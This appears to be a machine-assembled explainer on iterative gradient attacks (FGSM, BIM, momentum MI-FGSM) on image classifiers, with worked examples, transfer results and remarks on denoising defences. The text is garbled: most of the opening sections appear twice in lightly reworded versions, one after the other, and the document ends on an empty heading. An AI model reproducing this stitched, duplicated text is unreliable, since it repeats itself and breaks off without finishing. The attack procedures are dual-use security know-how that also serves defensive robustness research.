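# Iterative gradient attacks on image classifiers and the denoising defences against them

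## Image classifiers, input gradients and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Attackers usually target image classifiers with gradient attacks, which find the change to the pixels that raises the model's error fastest and move the image in that direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. Iterative attacks such as the basic iterative method (BIM) take many small steps and bring the image back within a fixed limit after each one. Denoising defences try to remove the alteration before the image reaches the classifier, which is attractive because the classifier itself doesn't have to change. Whether they work depends heavily on what the attacker knows and how success is measured.

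### What a classifier computes

A digital image is a list of numbers. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A digit in MNIST, the usual set of handwritten numerals, has 28 × 28 grey values, or 784. A neural-network classifier is a function F that takes such a list, x, and returns one number per class. The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a final operation called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), F(x)ᵢ is the probability that the image belongs to class i. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

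The loss is the single number that training uses to measure how wrong a prediction is. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write as J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class y. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it falls to 0.01, the loss rises to about 4.6.

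The loss depends on the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and on the pixels. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, with the images fixed, and changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises. Backpropagation computes both gradients by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. A diagram in *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) shows that the pass that computes a derivative for every weight can continue to the input, so the attacker's gradient takes little computation. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this gradient consists of 3,072 numbers, one per colour value. The sign of each number indicates whether the attacker should raise or lower that value, and its size indicates how fast the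 loss will respond, at least for small changes. Further from the original image, the gradient may point in a different direction.

### The discovery, and why noise is not enough

People were fooling simpler classifiers well before deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea back to 1988 and to work in 2004 on getting messages past linear spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started the modern literature with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a deep network assign it to a chosen wrong class. The changes were often invisible. The group also coined the term "adversarial examples". Recent work such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits them with the first observation,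 although NIST gives equal credit to Biggio and colleagues, who independently used gradients for the same purpose in 2013. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), a human could easily tell the Biggio group's altered digits from the originals.

Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits that misclassified about 2% of ordinary test images. Adversarial distortion raised the attacked network's error rate to 100%, while random Gaussian noise of the same size left error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%. Kurakin and colleagues add that adversarial images fool a classifier far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger.

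*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes that adversarial examples arise because tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. In a linear model, the output is the sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If the average magnitude of the weights is m, then raising each input with a positive weight by ε and lowering each input with a negative weight by ε raises the output by εmn. If the directions are random instead, the effects mostly cancel. The expected change in the output is then zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of n. For an image with 3,072 values and weights of equal magnitude, the output changes by 3,072εm in the first case and typically by about 55εm in the second, although each value changes by ε in both.

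Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the same thing to happen. NIST's taxonomy mentions another explanation, that classifiers rely on features which do not match human perception. Under either explanation, random testing is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

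### Norms and the budget ε

The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the altered image and the original. Its size is measured with a norm, and most papers use one of two. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|, regardless of how many values have changed. A perturbation counts as small if its norm is within the perturbation budget, ε, the largest norm the attacker may use. Under an L∞ budget, every value in the image may change at once, as long as none changes by more than ε.

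Take a pixel with the value 250, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8. The budget alone would allow anything from 242 to 258. But no valid image contains a value above 255, so the permitted values run from 242 to 255. If a gradient step lands on 257, the attacker sets the pixel back to 255; if it lands on 239, back to 242. This is clipping, and Kurakin and colleagues write it in one line, where x is the original value and x′ the proposed one:

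min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}

Many papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. This is the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses L∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Its L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

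These two CIFAR-10 budgets permit quite different attacks. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. An attacker with the L2 budget could instead move a single value by 127 of the 255 levels. Robustness under one norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness under the other. The size of a budget also has to be judged against the data. Goodfellow and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.25 on MNIST, which would be very large for photographs, because a pixel in a scanned digit is essentially either ink or paper and people can still read the perturbed digit.

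Using a small perturbation budget assumes that a small enough change never alters what the picture shows. It also assumes that attackers would restrict themselves to small changes, which is doubtful. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited". NIST describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had made these without gradients, using only simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Carlini and colleagues argue that small budgets are still worth studying because a model that fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

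### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder. The difference matters on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only cause the classifier to mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also targeted the class the network rated least likely, to get errors such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane. When there are only two classes, such as diseased and healthy, the two kinds of attack are the same.

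Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows its architecture and weights and can compute its gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the model's answers. A black-box attacker can still train a substitute model, attack that, and send the resulting images to the real target. This can work because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture and different training data.

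Once there is a defence in front of the classifier, whether the attacker accounts for it matters more than any of these distinctions. An oblivious attacker computes the attack on the classifier alone, while an adaptive attacker designs it against the classifier and defence together. Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, including one by Grosse and colleagues that retrained a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. This method caught 98.5% of the adversarial images from an oblivious attack. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the retrained network and succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger on average (an L2 distance of 2.26 instead of 2.05).

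The term "white-box" is used in two senses. NIST's definition includes knowledge of any defences. In the narrower sense, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights but may be oblivious to, or unaware of, a denoiser placed in front of it. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and call resistance to them an "absolute bare-minimum". They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key. This seems to me the right standard for security claims, and resistance to oblivious attacks alone is weak evidence that a defence is secure.

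## Image classifiers, input gradients and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Attacks on image classifiers usually use gradients. The attacker calculates which change to the pixels raises the model's error fastest, then alters the image in that direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. Iterative attacks such as the basic iterative method (BIM) take many small steps, and after each one they keep the image within a fixed distance of the original. Denoising defences try to remove the alteration before the image reaches the classifier, which is attractive because the classifier itself doesn't have to change. Whether they work depends heavily on what the attacker knows and how success is measured.

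### What a classifier computes

A digital image is a list of numbers. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A digit in MNIST, the usual set of handwritten numerals, has 28 × 28 grey values, or 784. A neural-network classifier is a function F that takes such a list, x, and returns one number per class. The network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a final operation called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), F(x)ᵢ is the probability the network assigns to class i. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability.

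Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong a prediction is. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class y of an image x. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) write it as J(x, y) = −log p(y | x) in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. A model that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. If the probability falls to 0.01, the loss rises to about 4.6.

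The loss depends on both the network's weights and the image's pixels. Training holds the images fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss increases. Backpropagation computes both gradients by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) shows in a diagram that the pass that computes a derivative for every weight can continue to the input. The attacker's gradient therefore takes little compute. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it consists of 3,072 numbers, one per colour value. The sign of each number indicates whether to raise or lower that value, and its size indicates how fast the loss will respond to small changes. The gradient may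 point in a different direction further from the original image.

### The discovery, and why noise is not enough

People were fooling simpler classifiers well before deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea to 1988 and to work in 2004 on getting messages past linear spam filters. The modern literature began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a deep network assign it a wrong class of their choosing. The changes they found were often invisible, and they coined the term "adversarial examples". Recent work such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits them with the first observation, although NIST gives equal credit to Biggio and colleagues, who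 independently used gradients for the same purpose in 2013. According to the survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), *Adversarial Examples*, humans could easily tell the digits that Biggio's group altered from the originals.

Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial distortion of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on networks that classified handwritten digits, with error rates of about 2% on ordinary test images. Adversarial distortion raised the attacked network's error rate to 100%, while Gaussian noise of the same size left error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%. Kurakin and colleagues add that adversarial images fool a classifier far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger.

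*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain how small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. The model's output is the sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and m is the average magnitude of a weight. If every input shifts by a tiny amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, all the shifts raise the output, by εmn in total. If the directions are random instead, the shifts mostly cancel. The expected change is then zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of n. For a picture with 3,072 values and weights of equal magnitude, the aligned shifts change the output by 3,072εm and random shifts typically change it by roughly 55εm, although each value moves by ε in both cases.

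Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the same thing to happen. NIST mentions another explanation, that classifiers rely on features which do not match human perception. Either way, random testing is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of producing a failure.

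### Norms and the budget ε

The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the altered image and the original. A norm measures its size, and most papers use one of two norms. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. A perturbation counts as small if its norm is at most ε, the perturbation budget set for the attacker. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker may change every value in the image at once, as long as no value changes by more than ε.

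Take a pixel with the value 250, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8. The budget alone would allow anything from 242 to 258. But no valid image contains a value above 255, so the permitted values run from 242 to 255. If a gradient step lands on 257, the attacker sets the pixel back to 255; if it lands on 239, back to 242. This is clipping, and Kurakin and colleagues write it in one line, where x is the original value and x′ the proposed one:

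min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}

Many papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Its L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

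The two CIFAR-10 budgets permit quite different attacks. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. An attacker with the L2 budget could instead change a single value by 127 of the 255 levels. Robustness under one norm therefore does not establish robustness under the other. The size of a budget also has to be judged against the data. Goodfellow and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.25 on MNIST, which would be very large for photographs, because a pixel in a scanned digit is essentially either ink or paper and people can still read the perturbed digits.

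Work on small perturbation budgets assumes that a small enough change never alters what the picture shows. It also assumes that attackers would restrict themselves to small changes, which is doubtful. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited". NIST describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. Carlini and colleagues still defend studying small budgets, because a model that fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

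### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder. The difference matters on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also targeted the class the network rated least likely, to get errors such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane. When there are only two classes, such as diseased and healthy, the two kinds of attack are the same.

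Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the model's outputs. But adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. A black-box attacker can therefore train a substitute model, attack that, and send the resulting images to the target.

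When a classifier has a defence in front of it, it matters even more whether the attacker takes that defence into account. An oblivious attacker computes the attack on the bare classifier, while an adaptive attacker designs it against the whole system. Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and showed how much the results can differ. One method, by Grosse and colleagues, retrained a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial images and caught 98.5% of those produced by an oblivious attack. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the retrained network and succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger on average (an L2 distance of 2.26 instead of 2.05).

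The term "white-box" can hide whether an attacker knows about the defence. NIST defines white-box attacks broadly enough to include knowledge of any defences. In the narrower sense, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights but may not know that a denoiser sits in front of it. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and call resistance to them an "absolute bare-minimum". They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which designers assume that the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something easy to replace, like a key. This seems the only reasonable standard for a security claim, because the designer of a defence rarely gets to choose who attacks it.

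### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share it labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Papers often report an attack's success rate instead, but they do not all calculate it the same way. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 45 after it, and the 10 images it originally got wrong are still wrong. The attack has succeeded on 50% of the images that were originally labelled correctly, but the error rate after the attack is 55%.

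Nobody can compute strict robust accuracy for a network of useful size. With a budget of 8, most values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take 17 different levels, so a single image has roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions, and Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images for which it finds no misclassified version. A better attack might still find one for some of those images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

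In an early example, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit classifier normally and another partly on adversarial examples. When they attacked the second network directly, it misclassified 17.9% of the images, for a robust accuracy of 82.1%. When they gave it images made by attacking the first network, it misclassified 19.6%, for a robust accuracy of 80.4%. The second attack succeeded more often despite using less access to the network, so the 82.1% estimate was too high, and 80.4% may well have been too.

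To tighten the bound, Croce and colleagues run four different attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones, and also accept results from outside attackers. The best CIFAR-10 classifier on their leaderboard in 2021 had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58%, which a further attack reduced only to 66.56%. Such agreement between attacks is reassuring but is not proof. Certified methods do prove a lower bound, though often a very cautious one. The leaderboard also excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each input, because standard attacks cannot reliably measure their robustness. Denoising defences often have at least one of these properties, so many of them have no standard score, and someone has to design an attack by hand to test them.

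### Marginal distributions and correlation

A norm treats each pixel as a separate quantity with its own allowance, so it does not capture some of the structure in real inputs. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, A and B, are each either dark or bright in 100 pictures. Both are dark in 45 pictures, both are bright in 45, only A is bright in 5 and only B is bright in 5. The marginal distribution of A, which is its distribution ignoring B, is 50 bright and 50 dark, and B has the same marginal distribution. Their correlation, which measures how closely two features rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.8.

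Randomly shuffling the B values among the pictures still leaves B bright in exactly 50 of them. Neither marginal distribution changes, so inspecting the pixels one at a time would reveal nothing, but the correlation drops to about zero. With more than two features, the correlations between all pairs form a table called the correlation matrix.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs are very strongly correlated. Huang and Mumford (1999), in *Statistics of Natural Images and Models*, measured brightness on a logarithmic scale in about 4,000 photographs. The standard deviation was 0.79 for a single pixel but only 0.26 for the difference between two horizontal neighbours, which implies a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation weakens with distance, and *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) reports that it does so in nearly the same way throughout the image.

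Even the full correlation matrix leaves a lot out. Simoncelli (2008), in *Capturing Visual Image Properties with Probabilistic Models*, points out that many different distributions share the same correlations. When he drew random images from the simplest distribution that reproduces how correlation falls off with distance in photographs, they looked like clouds.

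## From one gradient step to many clipped steps (2014–2017)

In 2013, finding an adversarial example meant solving a slow optimisation problem for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to supply new examples throughout a network's training, and in 2014 they published one that computes a single gradient and takes a single step. Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step many times, which made the attack stronger on the network used to compute the gradients but, at first, weaker on other networks.

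### The fast gradient sign method

Close to an image x, the loss behaves almost like a linear function of the pixels. If gᵢ is the gradient's entry for the i-th value in the image and δᵢ is the change to that value, then

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants the right-hand side to be as large as possible, while no value moves by more than ε. Because an L∞ budget limits each value separately, the attacker can maximise each term on its own. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. Doing this for every value at once gives FGSM:

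x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). The size of gᵢ affects how much moving the i-th value raises the loss, but not how far the attacker should move it. Even a value with a tiny gradient moves by the full ε, because its allowance can't be transferred to another value.

All the values share an L2 budget, so the best step is proportional to the gradient itself, ε · g/‖g‖₂, and makes the largest changes to the values that affect the loss most. Suppose an image has two values, the gradient is (1, 0.2) and ε is 1. The best L∞ step is (1, 1), with a predicted rise in the loss of 1.2. The best L2 step is about (0.98, 0.20), with a predicted rise of about 1.02.

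For some models, FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation. Logistic regression, a simple two-class model, computes a weighted sum of the pixels, and its loss rises steadily as that sum moves in the wrong direction. The sign step moves the sum as far as the budget permits. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On deep networks, FGSM only approximates the worst perturbation, but a deep digit classifier still misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional network misclassified 87.15% on CIFAR-10.

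Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that deep networks are close to linear. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the idea by counting the pieces that a straight line passes through. It found significantly more of them in the FGSM direction than in random directions, and concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. That conclusion seems a little strong to me, since a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. But the finding does mean that the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide by the time the attacker has moved the full ε.

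### The basic iterative method

The obvious remedy is to take a smaller step and compute the gradient again. Kurakin and colleagues did this with BIM, which many later papers call I-FGSM:

X₀ = X

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{Xₙ + α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y))}

The first line sets the starting point. In the second, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image Xₙ, moves every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips each resulting value X′ to min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}, as before. X is always the value in the original image. If the attacker clipped around the previous image instead, the perturbation could keep growing at every step.

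Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. They ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, a rule of thumb meant to let the image reach the edge of the budget while limiting computation. For budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32, this gives 5, 10, 20 and 36 steps. A pixel value that always moves in the same direction needs only ε steps to reach its limit. The extra steps help values that first move in the wrong direction, because each wrong step takes another to undo. With a budget of 16, a value can make two wrong moves and still reach the far limit. At this budget, BIM needs 20 passes of backpropagation per image, while FGSM needs one.

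In the targeted version, the least-likely-class attack, the attacker first finds the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original image, y_LL, and then lowers the loss for that class:

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{Xₙ − α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y_LL))}

Apart from the label, the only change is the minus sign. The step, the clipping and the number of steps stay the same.

### A worked example with two pixels

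Take an image with two pixels, a and b, which both start at 0, and let the loss be

J = a + b(0.2 − a)

The budget is 1, so each pixel may end anywhere between −1 and 1 (the example ignores the usual pixel range). The classifier makes a mistake when J exceeds 1. The gradient is 1 − b for pixel a and 0.2 − a for pixel b.

The gradient at the start is (1, 0.2). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.2 there, which would be enough, but the actual loss is 1 + 1 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.2, and the attack fails. Once a exceeds 0.2, raising b lowers the loss, but FGSM still raises both because it uses only the gradient at the start. A shorter step in the same direction would also fail, because the loss along the line a = b peaks at 0.36, when both pixels are at 0.6.

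BIM with a step of 0.25 does better:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Pixels (a, b) after clipping | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.24 |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.05) | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 |
| 3 | (1, −0.3) | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.89 |
| 4 | (1.25, −0.55) | (1, −0.5) | 1.40 |
| 5 | (1.5, −0.8) | (1, −0.75) | 1.60 |
| 6 | (1.75, −0.8) | (1, −1) | 1.80 |

After the first step, a is above 0.2 and the gradient for b has changed sign, so b reverses direction. The loss passes 1 at the fourth step. The fifth step would take a to 1.25, but clipping returns it to 1, while b continues towards −1. At the sixth step the image reaches (1, −1), where the loss is 1.8, the highest value in the permitted square. The budget is four steps wide, so Kurakin and colleagues' rule would have stopped the attack after five steps, just short of the corner but well past the point of misclassification.

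### How much stronger the iterative attacks were

Kurakin and colleagues compared the three attacks on Google's Inception v3 network, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They measured top-1 accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the network ranks the true class first, and top-5 accuracy, which counts it as correct if the true class is among the top five.

FGSM gained little from a larger budget. In a second paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured a top-1 error of about 63–69% for budgets from 2 to 32, compared with about 22% on clean images. Accuracy fell further beyond 32 and was close to zero at 128, but a perturbation that large also made the images unrecognisable to people.

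Kurakin and colleagues found that the least-likely-class attack was much stronger than FGSM, raising the top-1 error to 76.7% at ε = 2, 94.5% at ε = 4, and 99.3% at ε = 16. BIM was in between, though its results are harder to interpret. It beat FGSM for ε below 48 but then stopped improving. Even at small budgets, the top-1 error it caused rose slowly, from 68.6% at ε = 2 to 74.1% at ε = 16.

This plateau is probably a quirk of the first experiments. The least-likely-class attack caused errors on nearly every image with the same budget, step size and number of steps, so the budget allowed successful perturbations that BIM failed to find. BIM doesn't seem to plateau in general. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) attacked another copy of Inception v3 with the same step size of 1, and BIM's success rate quickly reached 100% as the budget grew.

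Goyal and Chaudhari (2026) also found a large white-box advantage for BIM over FGSM in *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack*. They ran both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, and Inception v3's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 35.6% under FGSM and to 2.5% under BIM. The comparison is rough because they state no perturbation budget and leave the clipping out of their formula for BIM.

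### The reverse result for transfer

Kurakin and colleagues also measured how well the attacks transferred among four networks: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random weights, a third copy with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. They perturbed 1,000 images with a budget of 16 and kept those that the source network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The transfer rate is the share of these images that another network also misclassified.

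On other networks, the attacks ranked in the reverse order of their success on the network used to generate the images. FGSM's top-1 transfer rates were 47–59%, BIM's were 30–46%, and those of the least-likely-class attack were only 9–15%, although it almost never failed on the original network.

Part of the gap arises because the transfer rate counts only images on which the attack fooled the source network. FGSM fooled fewer images, and those may well have been the easiest, which would inflate its rate. Kurakin and colleagues also reported the target networks' error rates on all 1,000 perturbed images, including those that had not fooled the source network. These rates were much closer for FGSM (45–55%) and BIM (40–51%), but still clearly lower for the least-likely-class attack (27–35%). They include images that the target would have got wrong without any attack. The transfer rate is more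 relevant to an attacker who can choose which images to send, and the error rate on all images to one who has to fool the target on a given set.

### The overfitting hypothesis

Kurakin and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that iterative attacks might overfit to the source network, much as a model can memorise its training data and then do badly on new data. Dong and colleagues developed the idea. Networks trained on the same task learn similar but not identical boundaries between classes, so one network may misclassify small regions around an image that others classify correctly. An attack that follows the gradient closely can end up in such a region, and the resulting image fools only the source network. FGSM's single large step is too crude to find these regions and depends on broad features of the loss, which other networks are more likely to share.

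If this is right, more steps should hurt transfer. Dong and colleagues found that BIM's success on networks other than the source gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet models, also found that fewer iterations usually transferred better.

The hypothesis also implies that attacking several networks at once should improve transfer, just as more training data reduces overfitting. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the combination, and tested the images on a fourth. BIM now transferred better than FGSM in all four arrangements. With Inception v3 as the fourth network, BIM succeeded on 72.1% of images and FGSM on 45.7%. I think this is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because only the number of source networks changed.

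### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' own attack, MI-FGSM, is BIM with a memory. Instead of following the current gradient alone, it follows a running total of the gradients so far:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y)/‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total starts at zero. Before adding a new gradient, the attacker divides it by the sum of its absolute values, because gradient sizes vary a lot between steps and a single large one could otherwise dominate the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total is kept at each step. With μ = 0 the method is ordinary BIM, and with μ = 1 all previous gradients have equal weight. Transfer was best at around μ = 1. The step size is α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so the image stays within the L∞ budget even without clipping.

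On the two-pixel example, momentum does slightly worse than BIM. The gradient for b is negative at the second step, but the running total is still positive, so b increases once more before falling. After four steps the image is at (1, 0) with a loss of exactly 1, whereas BIM had already reached 1.4. Momentum is meant to help the attack work on other networks, because a brief change in the gradient, which might lead towards an image that fools only one network, has less influence on the direction of the steps. Dong and colleagues compared successive perturbations and found that MI-FGSM's direction was steadier than BIM's.

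The main comparison used a budget of 16, ten steps and 1,000 images that all the models classified correctly. On Inception v3, the network used to craft the attacks, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of the images, and BIM and MI-FGSM on 100%. The same adversarial images fooled ResNet-152, which has a different architecture, in 25.3% of cases for FGSM, 16.2% for BIM and 35.6% for MI-FGSM. Across the 12 pairs of normally trained networks, FGSM transferred better than BIM in ten, and MI-FGSM transferred better than both in all 12, so an attacker no longer had to choose between strength on the source network and transfer to others.

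Three of the networks had been trained on adversarial examples made from other models, and they remained difficult to attack. MI-FGSM succeeded against them on at most 26.1% of images when it used a single source network. With six source networks, its success rate rose to between 23.3% and 40.3%. The method won both attack contests, untargeted and targeted, at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, where the organisers ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence.

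### Overfitting or simply larger perturbations?

Dong and colleagues mentioned a less interesting explanation for momentum's success. Steadier steps move more pixel values all the way to the limit ε, which gives the perturbation a larger L2 norm, and larger perturbations may transfer better. With ten steps of ε/10, a value reaches the limit only if every step goes in the same direction. If ε is 16, a single step in the opposite direction reduces the total change to 12.8, whereas FGSM changes practically every value by the full 16.

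*Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021) used the L2 norm of the perturbations to explain why FGSM transfers better than PGD, a close relative of BIM that usually starts from a random point. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) found a strong correlation between BIM's transfer rate and the L2 norm of its perturbations. It also found that BIM transfers better than FGSM given enough iterations, which doesn't fit the simple view that additional steps cause overfitting.

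The smaller size of BIM's perturbations probably explains much of its disadvantage in transfer, but the direction of a perturbation must matter too. Except at pixel values near 0 or 255, FGSM's perturbation has the largest L2 norm that the L∞ budget allows. MI-FGSM transfers better than FGSM with the same budget, as does BIM when there are several source networks, even though their perturbations are no larger than FGSM's and usually smaller.

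Step size also affects how well attacks transfer. In targeted attacks with a budget of 20, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that the best step was about 15. More iterations made transfer worse with a step of 5 but better with large steps. The proposed explanation is that large steps keep the attack from settling on a solution that works only against the source networks. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) also found that larger steps helped several momentum attacks, though the best settings varied by attack.

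So single-step attacks transfer better only under particular conditions. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, found the opposite on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training). When they transferred attacks between these networks, accuracy was 63.1% under FGSM and 59.0% under 20-step PGD. Among networks trained to make diverse predictions, the figures were 60.0% and 51.1%.

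### Transfer in 2025 and 2026

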